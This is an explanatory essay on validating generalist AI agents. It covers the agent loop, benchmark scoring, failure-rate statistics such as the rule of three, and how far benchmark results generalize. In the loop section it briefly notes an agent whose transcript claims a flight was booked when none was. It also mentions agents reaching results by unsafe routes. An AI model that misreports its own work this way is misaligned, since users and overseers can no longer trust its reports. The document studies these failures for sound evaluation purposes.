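# Why generalist AI agents are hard to validate

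## What is a generalist agent, and what would it mean to validate one?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text, running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops. It acts through tools, which may read a file, search the web, change a calendar or send an email. A generalist agent is one that its developer offers for many kinds of tasks without listing them in advance. Such products reached a wide public in 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's assistant Muse within six weeks of its launch, according to company figures cited in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents on everyday tasks.

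Validation is the engineering term for gathering evidence of whether a system will do what its users need. People who hand their errands to a generalist agent, and companies that sell one, need that evidence. It has to cover requests that nobody has written down, which makes a generalist agent harder to validate than most software.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile a folder of receipts against an expenses spreadsheet and email the result to an accountant. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work, handles a request, and other agents follow much the same pattern.

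The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a text called the prompt. It contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, the agent's permissions (which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user), a note on the local environment and finally the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool.

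In this case the model's first response would probably be a request to list the folder. The harness runs the command, appends the file names to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model then requests each receipt in turn, followed by the spreadsheet. Once the prompt contains a receipt for $48.20 and a spreadsheet row for $42.80, the model requests an edit that flags the row. Then it requests the email tool. If the permissions require approval for outgoing mail, the harness waits for the user's approval; otherwise it sends the email. Finally, the model returns a message saying it has sent the reconciliation, and the loop ends because the message contains no tool request.

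The loop ends when the agent stops making tool requests, and nothing in it checks that the totals are right or that the email arrived. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools that users add from elsewhere, which need their own safeguards. The prompt grows with every round, and once it passes a set size, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. An agent with several hundred receipts to check may therefore finish without the full text of the early ones.

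### From fixed workflow to generalist

The receipts job does not need an agent. A programmer could write a fixed sequence in which a model extracts the amount from each receipt and ordinary code looks up the matching row, lists the differences and fills in an email template. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow, a system in which code fixes the steps in advance, and defines an agent as a system in which the model directs its own steps and tool use.

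Some companies prefer workflows even when they could use agents. *Building an internal agent* is an engineer's account of automation at the company Imprint. The engineer first believed that a model with tools could handle arbitrarily complex work, but ended up supporting code-driven workflows as well, because ordinary software solved some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly.

A narrow agent lies further along the scale. It chooses its own actions, but its developer confines it to a stated set of tasks, tools or steps. Codex is one, at least as a product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes others, including an agent that prepares and obtains insurance approvals for clinicians. Muse is at the far end, along with OpenClaw, a personal assistant backed by a nonprofit foundation. Their users ask them to handle shopping, bills, appointments and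 travel plans as they come up.

The boundary between narrow and generalist agents is less firm than product descriptions suggest. Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in each of five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, and the average success rate was 42.2% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 43.0% in OpenClaw. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, so they had no obvious reason to favor Codex. A coding agent with access to files and a command line can evidently do a good deal of household paperwork. Codex is narrow largely because OpenAI offers it for coding, and users can give it other work, such as handling receipts.

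Researchers do not agree on how broad an agent's abilities must be for it to count as general. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, found one project that claimed generality for handling objects in various indoor settings and another that claimed it for web tasks across travel, information services and shopping. Their own definition requires consistently high performance across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially ones unlike the agent's training examples. A product can be advertised as a generalist agent without meeting this demanding standard, so validation would have to show whether it does.

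Breadth of tasks is also different from freedom in choosing steps and from length of unattended work. (Researchers call the length of task that an agent can manage its time horizon.) A translation service that accepts any document but always runs the same two steps is broad but has no freedom to choose its steps. Engineers at Anthropic built a harness in which three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, produced complete applications over several hours of autonomous coding, which is long work of a single kind. A household assistant may need only minutes to suggest a restaurant before it gets an unrelated question about a phone bill. Most deployed agents do little work unattended. In the 2025 survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

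Each of these properties makes testing harder. A broader agent needs tests for more requests, and an agent with more freedom can carry out each request in more ways. In a long run, an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

### Verification, validation and reliability

Engineering standards distinguish between verifying a product and validating it. In the current standard from the engineering body IEEE (2024), verification means checking whether the result of each development activity meets that activity's requirements, and validation means checking whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

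The developer of the receipts agent can verify many things, such as that the spreadsheet tool saves changes to the right file, or that the harness never sends mail without approval when the settings require it. Validating the agent requires knowing its intended use. An accountant may expect a restaurant receipt to match a card charge that includes the tip, or may want disputed rows left alone, even though the user's request mentions neither. The developer of a narrow accounting product can interview accountants and write down such expectations. A generalist agent's intended use is whatever its users want to do with it, so its developer may have validated very little even after verifying every component.

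Reliability has a stricter meaning. IEEE's *Software Reliability*, a reference page, defines it as the probability that a system performs its required functions without failure for a specified time under specified operating conditions. In symbols,

R(t) = P(T > t | E),

where T is the time of the first failure, t is the period of interest and E is the environment.

The definition must include the environment E because without it there is no single failure rate to estimate. Software fails not from wear but when an input or condition triggers a fault that was present from the start, so its failure rate depends on how often those triggers occur. The same receipts agent might run for months without failure on printed receipts in one currency and fail weekly on handwritten ones in three. Testers of conventional software therefore sample inputs from the distribution they expect in use, which they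 call the operational profile.

A generalist agent has no stated environment, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) finds that the rest of the definition is also hard to apply. An agent may meet arbitrary web pages, tools and instructions, so there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to average a failure rate. Its operating conditions drift as the surrounding software, data and user behavior change. Failure is also ambiguous, since an agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the classical formula would rest on assumptions that do not hold. They instead measure behavior directly, for example by testing whether an agent repeats its successes and whether it copes with a reworded request.

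Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, have more confidence in the established methods. In their view, a reliability claim is meaningful once it comes with a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the intended users, inputs, tools and conditions) and documented evidence. The evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a developer who changes a prompt, a model or a tool needs to retest the affected parts.

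The disagreement is mostly about sequence, because Rabanser and colleagues also want formal operating conditions eventually. Neither approach yet supplies them for a generalist agent. Pan, Hong and Xie's method starts from an operating envelope, which a product open to any request does not have.

### How a benchmark makes a score

Much of the published evidence about agents comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each run, and a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. ShellBench is a useful example because it describes how everyday requests were turned into a number.

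Koc and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, starting from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. They grouped the requests by similarity and kept the 250 largest groups. A model discarded the incoherent groups and wrote a typical scenario for each of the remaining 233. Developers used these scenarios to build tasks, each with a realistic workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and outdated documents. Human reviewers rejected tasks that seemed unfair or unrealistic.

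Ninety of the tasks have a rubric of 5 to 13 true-or-false criteria, and a separate model acts as the grader, deciding the criteria one at a time. A run passes only if it meets every criterion. The score is then simple arithmetic:

score = runs that pass ÷ all runs.

Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a pass. In one ShellBench task, the agent must find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. An old listing shows one candidate as open, but an email confirms a private hire there that evening. Agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 runs (98%), but only 220 runs (26%) passed. Another 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the required sources. The rubric is defensible, since the request included the sources and a careful user would want to check them. But a reader who sees only the score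 cannot tell how many runs chose the wrong venue and how many only left out sources.

Averaging also hides how common each kind of request is, because every task counts equally in the total. Requests outside the 250 largest groups were excluded from the benchmark. The average hides severity too, because a safety failure counts as one failure, just as a missing file name does. Of the runs that met every criterion for correct work, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. Koc and colleagues did not measure actual harm, so the separate safety figures count only broken rules.

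An average pass rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent passes the same task. Across all combinations of model and harness in ShellBench, 42.9% of runs passed. If each agent either always passed or always failed a given task, all three attempts at a task would have succeeded in 42.9% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 42.9% chance of passing, the figure would have been 0.429³, or about 8%. The actual figure was 26.5%. The same average is compatible with anything between those extremes, and the difference matters to users, who can learn to avoid tasks that an agent always fails but cannot plan around random failures.

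A score also depends on both the model and the harness. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed 65.3% of its runs in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Faults in the benchmark can matter more than the model or the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published scientific results, and Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after staff fixed grading errors and used a less constrained harness. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that developers new to work on harnesses often run common benchmarks, see a composite score move by a few points and have no idea why.

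Adding environments to a benchmark does not by itself make it a test of generality. *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that existing evaluations typically test a single agent in many environments. It finds no unified evaluation that compares agents of different architectures and measures how well they operate in unfamiliar settings.

### Capability and dependability

Agents in late 2026 can do this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall average in ShellBench, 62.5%, under a rule that fails a run for one missed criterion. Given three attempts at a task, it succeeded at least once in 75.1% of cases and all three times in 48.8%. In roughly a quarter of cases, it passed on one attempt and failed on another. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation may come from the grader, but a success on a different attempt doesn't much help a user who needs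 the receipts right this month.

Greater capability may solve the problem without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent that succeeded at everything would be perfectly consistent, but they observe that current agents are far from that limit on realistic tasks. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and combined measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. As accuracy rose, the score improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks. They chose the score's weights themselves and used one harness per benchmark. Their sample also predates the strongest models in ShellBench, so the trend may have improved since. The contrast between the two benchmarks is still discouraging for generalist agents, because reliability improved less on the tasks that most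 resemble theirs.

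## How many tests would it take to show that an agent is reliable?

Suppose the receipts agent completes 300 test jobs without a mistake. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 jobs would do the same about three times in four, so the result does not prove that the agent never fails. It does put an upper limit on how often the agent fails, which a developer can use to work out how much testing a given claim of reliability needs.

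### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run fails. Assume for now that p is the same for every run and that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, and the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

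(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 such runs and 0.1% after 3,000.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that a trial with no recorded cases does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

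The formula applies only if every run succeeds, and even a good agent may fail one. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 470 runs to support the same claim.

The limit also applies only to the average failure rate across the whole test, so an agent could stay under 1% overall while often failing at an uncommon kind of task. Drug researchers have the same worry about patients of different ages and sexes, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply the rule to each subgroup. For an agent with 50 kinds of task, that means 300 clean runs of each, or 15,000 in all. Each of the 50 limits still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a developer who wants 95% confidence in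 all of them at once needs about 690 clean runs of each kind, or more than 34,000 in all.

It takes fewer runs to show that an agent is unreliable. The best model in ShellBench failed more than a third of its runs, and a few hundred runs are plenty to measure a rate that high. The rule of three matters more for simple jobs that agents nearly always get right, and for rare failures that do serious damage, such as deleting a user's files.

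### Testing in proportion to use

In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, John Musa (1993), an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, gave testers a systematic way to describe the mix of inputs they expect in use and to divide their tests to match. This description, called the operational profile, is in practice a list of the system's operations with the probability of each.

In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a telephone service that forwarded calls and faxes to numbers its subscribers chose. Its testers assigned 85 of their 500 test cases, or 17%, to handling fax calls, in line with the operational profile. Musa reports that such percentages are usually not difficult to find, because an earlier release or the product's business case often contains them, and that a reasonable guess is much better than no profile.

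For an agent, the overall success rate is a weighted average:

success rate = sum over all kinds of task of (share of requests × success rate on that kind).

Take an agent that succeeds on 99% of office tasks and 70% of travel tasks. Its developer, expecting mostly office work, splits the tests 90/10 and gets

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%.

The users turn out to want more help with travel, and their requests split 40/60:

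0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 70% = 81.6%.

The failure rate has gone from 3.9% to 18.4%, almost five times as high, though the agent has not changed. More tests with the original split would have made the 3.9% figure more precise but would not have corrected it.

A developer who recorded the results by kind of task can recalculate the overall success rate once the real split is known. But 1,000 tests split 90/10 include only 100 travel tasks, so the 70% success rate on those has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The tester decides how many tests each kind should get, giving more to kinds that are common or have uncertain results, and then weights the results by actual use. In the 40/60 case, 83 office tests and 577 travel tests give the same precision as 1,000 tests drawn at random from users' requests. This saves about a third of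 the tests, but the tester has to know the kinds and have a rough idea of the success rate on each. A telephone service has a complete list of its operations, but the developer of a generalist agent has to construct one by sorting past requests into groups, and new requests may not fit any of them.

### Requests of a kind nobody has tested

The developer can estimate how often that will happen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. Sort a sample of N requests into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the Good–Turing estimate is

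probability that the next request is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N.

The estimate comes from considering the last request in the sample. If the N requests arrived in random order, each is equally likely to have come last. The last request was of a new kind only if no other request in the sample was of that kind, which is true of N₁ of them, so the chance that it was new is N₁/N. The estimate assumes that the next request is about as likely to be new as the last one was.

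If 150 of 1,000 sampled requests are each the only one of their kind, about 15% of future requests will be of kinds that aren't in the sample. If the developer tests every kind in the sample and finds a weighted success rate of 99%, the success rate over all requests could still be anywhere from 84%, if the agent fails at all the new requests, to just over 99%, if it succeeds at all of them. Testing the same kinds more times cannot narrow that range.

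The 15% estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts requests into kinds. If booking a flight and booking a train count as one kind, fewer kinds appear only once and the estimate falls, even though the agent is no more reliable. The developer therefore has to sort by differences that affect whether the agent succeeds, but may not know what those are until it fails. The sample also has to come from the people who will use the product, because early enthusiasts may make different requests from everyone else.

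### Failure rates too low to test

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure would do. RIT's course slides, *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, reproduce Musa's suggested targets. The last column below applies the rule of three to hours instead of runs, so supporting a target of λ failures per hour takes 3/λ hours of running without a failure.

| Cost of one failure | Target (failures per hour) | Clean running needed for 95% confidence |
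|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10⁻¹ | 30 hours |
| $1,000 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 hours (about 4 months) |
| One or two deaths | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (about 340 years) |
| Hundreds of deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) |

The last target is the one used in aviation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it comes from the goal that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. European rules call such a failure "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024), a training firm, explains as not expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Less severe failures have looser targets, and an "extremely remote" one may happen a few times in the life of the type.

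These numbers are more reasonable than they look. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also cite a target of 10⁻¹² per hour for a safety processor on urban trains.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure is also too little data for a good estimate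 of the failure rate.

Testers could also try to extrapolate from debugging. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, one that starts from the tester's beliefs and updates them on the evidence. If a tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failure, then

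probability of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is even. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Outside aviation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as human drivers, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any at the time, would take about 12.5 years to do this, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

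That is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. To have a good chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 500 years and 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take nearly 10,000 years. Road testing is practical only for more common failures, such as reported crashes. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month, would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported crashes was no higher than the human rate.

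Agents are cheaper to copy than cars or aircraft. Butler and Finelli assumed that a test budget would rarely cover more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight system, whereas a developer can run thousands of agents at once. Showing that an agent deletes the wrong files in fewer than one run in a million takes 3 million clean runs. At a dollar a run, that would cost $3 million, but with so many agents running in parallel it wouldn't take 500 years. The target isn't especially strict, since an agent that just met it would delete the wrong files ten times a day if 10 million users each made one request a day.

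### When the assumptions fail

All of these figures assume independent runs, stable use and an unchanged system. Agents tend to violate all three assumptions, which nearly always makes the test record look better than it should.

Thirty tasks attempted ten times each also make 300 runs. If the agent always passes or always fails a given task, the nine repeats add no information, and the limit is 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. Real agents fall in between, as they did in ShellBench. A tester who wants to know how reliable an agent is across many tasks should therefore use most of the runs on different tasks.

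The way people use a generalist agent changes, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that testers had no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The weighted average above can do part of this conversion when the kinds of task stay the same and only their shares change. It doesn't help when users bring new kinds of task, or when an attacker picks the input that the agent handles worst.

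The hardest condition to meet may be that the system does not change. Strictly, any change, even a bug fix, resets the count of clean runs to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long period without failure. A developer who released a new version every month and wanted 3 million clean runs of each would have to complete 100,000 a day. Retesting only the affected parts takes less work, but it is hard to tell which parts of an agent a new model affects.

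The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, 300 clean runs support a limit of 2%, not 1%. A grader can also make the opposite mistake. If it wrongly fails one good run in 1,000, it would raise 3,000 false alarms in 3 million runs, and a person would have to check each one.

### Evidence beyond counting clean runs

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the money, and they reject the idea that their earlier work set a fixed limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. The table above suggests that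 it is quite practical for an agent whose mistakes cost $10.

Knowledge from before the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. The Bayesian formula counts it as extra hours of clean running. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to b clean hours and the test adds t₀ more, the probability of running a further t hours without failure is (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). But a tester who wants even odds of a million further clean hours, and can test for only 1,000, needs earlier evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on what the tester believed beforehand.

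A developer's track record rarely justifies high confidence in its next system. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the tester had no prior view of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, that is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new release resembles the old ones. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgment to keep a role in claims about dependability because certainty is rarely available, and they want a formal treatment of how confident the experts are.

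Another proposal is to have a second system check the first. If each missed one dangerous action in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million, and a few thousand runs of each would support the claim. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can establish independence at such low rates without the testing it is supposed to replace. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments with separately written programs, which found some benefit but much less than independence would give, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Some requests may well be hard for both language models in the same way.

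Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the test setup and the method for judging results can be trusted. A simulated inbox can give an agent thousands of jobs overnight, but even a million runs without a failure are evidence about real inboxes only to the extent that the simulation includes the things that cause trouble in them.

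The most direct approach to rare failures uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A request that produced no harmful answer may still have a 1% chance of producing one next time, so they estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test request, either by sampling many responses or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

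They then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, the points fall roughly on a straight line. By extending the line, they can estimate, for example, how dangerous the worst of 100,000 requests will be from only 1,000 test requests, even if none of those produced a harmful answer.

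Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across their tests of the worst request, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. For example, a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

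A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it would be enough to distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that may never happen. Applying the method to agents would take more computation than these experiments did. Jones and colleagues kept the computation low in most of them by calculating the probability of one specific answer in a single step, which isn't possible for an agent's run because tool results arrive along the way. Sampling 1,000 requests 100 times each would take 100,000 runs. The developer also has to name the bad behavior in advance, which is possible for deleting files but harder for failures that nobody has thought of. And Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their simulated deployment from the same source, so their forecasts cover larger numbers of requests but not different kinds of requests.

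## Does success on tested tasks predict success on new ones?

The calculations in the previous section apply to new tasks that come from the same source as the tests. Users also give a generalist agent other kinds of tasks, and its developer can vouch for its performance on those only if success in testing carries over to them. To check this, the developer needs tests that differ from the tasks used to build the agent about as much as real requests will.

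### Four levels of generality

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) sorts agent benchmarks into levels by how broad a claim a good score should support. Each level needs its own kind of held-out set, which contains test tasks the developer has not seen. The broader the claim, the more these tasks must differ from the ones the developer worked with.

| Level | What to hold out | Example for the receipts agent | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
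|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | New examples from the same source | More receipts from the same shops | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Examples from changed conditions | A spreadsheet with a new layout | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Whole tasks | Preparing a tax return | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Whole domains | Planning a vacation | 0 of 2 |

The last column covers the 17 benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed. They gave credit generously, even to designers who only said they intended to add a held-out set. Seven of the benchmarks had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one.

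An agent can score well by taking shortcuts if a benchmark lacks the right held-out set. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites and two simple tools. The leading agent in 2024, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on Reddit, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This shortcut would fail if Reddit changed its addresses, and it wouldn't help on an unfamiliar site. The approach was legitimate because STeP was designed for tasks known in advance. But a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would have learned little about how STeP would do on the company's own sites.

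Whole domains are the hardest thing to hold out for testing. A tester can easily collect another hundred receipts, but a new domain needs its own working environment, tools and a grader that can recognize good work in it. The sample is also small, because its size is the number of domains. If an agent does well in all ten unseen domains it is tested on, it could still do badly in up to 26% of all domains, at 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Running more tasks in each of the ten would not lower that limit.

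Even that figure holds only if the tester picked the ten at random from a list of domains, and no agreed list exists. Zhang and colleagues suggest building one from the industry categories that North American governments use for economic statistics. A developer would then have to say where in the hierarchy an agent had been shown to work, for instance in ticket booking, which falls under travel, which falls under web tasks.

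Once a test is published, it no longer shows how well new agents handle unfamiliar domains, because developers can prepare for the ones it contains. If they know that a hidden domain is insurance claims, they can add tools and instructions for it, and the next agent's score will measure its performance in a familiar domain. Keeping the domains secret slows this down, but developers who receive a score for each new version can still learn which changes help. A lasting test of general-purpose agents would therefore need a steady supply of new domains.

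### Do scores on different benchmarks agree?

Without such a test, the argument that results carry over starts from existing scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?*, a 2026 paper on benchmark validity, cites a comparison by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on 12 tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no such pattern.) *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. If capability is mostly one thing, a model that does well on the tested tasks should also do well on new ones.

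A correlation of 0.73 means that scores on one test account for only about half of the variation in scores on another (0.73 squared is 0.53). Model size explains part of this agreement, since the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters in a model. Almost any two tests will roughly agree when a comparison includes both very weak and very strong models, but a company choosing between three leading models can expect less agreement.

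Scores on some pairs of benchmarks are almost uncorrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions, was 0.04. *APTBench* (2025) provides more direct evidence on agents. It found weak, mostly negative correlations between four agent benchmarks and general benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. *PACE* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that agents' tasks draw on abilities, such as planning and verification, that cheaper tests already measure. The two positions are compatible because *APTBench* compared total scores, whereas *PACE* proposes selecting the individual questions that best predict an agent's performance.

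Safety results seem to carry over even less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on several agent safety benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.22 between them, too low to infer a common safety factor. A good score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do on another.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Even a high correlation only helps to rank models, not to predict how often the best one will succeed. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 13.3% on the olympiad problems in the hard version of OlymMATH. Both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) explains such gaps by rating what each question demands.

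Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one demand of a question from 0 to 5 or more. Some cover abilities such as logical reasoning, some cover fields of knowledge, and one covers the volume of work. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above its ability on that scale.

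To predict success, the researchers trained a statistical model on the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They judged this predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the language model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. A predictor that uses only the language model's average score gives every question the same chance, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than random guessing.

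The hard part was predicting results on tasks and benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues had left out of the training data. They compared their method with two others that used the question's text. One was a language model trained to predict success, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
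|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From withheld tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From withheld benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The three methods looked about equally good on familiar tasks, but the one based on word embeddings was no better than guessing on unfamiliar benchmarks. A method for predicting success, like an agent, can do well on familiar tasks and fail on new ones, so it also needs to be tested on unfamiliar tasks.

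The figures in the table are averages over the 15 models, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work gives results for each one. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand ratings fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prediction gets worse on unfamiliar material because their questions did not cover every combination of demands and few were hard enough to reach the limits of the best models. The shortage of hard questions is probably a bigger problem now, because much stronger models have since come out.

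These were language models answering questions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried something similar on agents that write software. They used item response theory, the method behind standardized tests such as the SAT, and split an agent's ability into a part for the model (m) and a part for the harness (h). With d as the difficulty of the task,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + h − d)).

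If m + h equals the task's difficulty, d, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if the task is one point easier and falls to 27% if it is one point harder. For a task that no agent had tried, Ge and colleagues estimated d from its description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution.

Prediction worked best for new combinations of a known model and a known harness, with an AUROC above 0.92 on both benchmarks tested. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84. For two benchmarks withheld entirely, the best method reached 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for a simple baseline and 0.91 for a predictor that had seen all the results.

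That is better than guessing, but conditions were favorable. All four benchmarks consist of programming tasks, so even the withheld ones were in a familiar domain. Benchmark tasks also come with tests and a reference solution, which a user's request lacks. When Ge and colleagues rated tasks from the description alone, predictions got worse on every benchmark, though only slightly on one.

### Agents that pass the examples and fail the job

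The case against extrapolating from tested tasks is strongest when a developer has worked on those same tasks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 jobs in which the product was an agent. In ten jobs, the coding agent started with an empty folder and a written requirement. One of these ten was to build an agent that translates scientific papers and shows the original and translation side by side.

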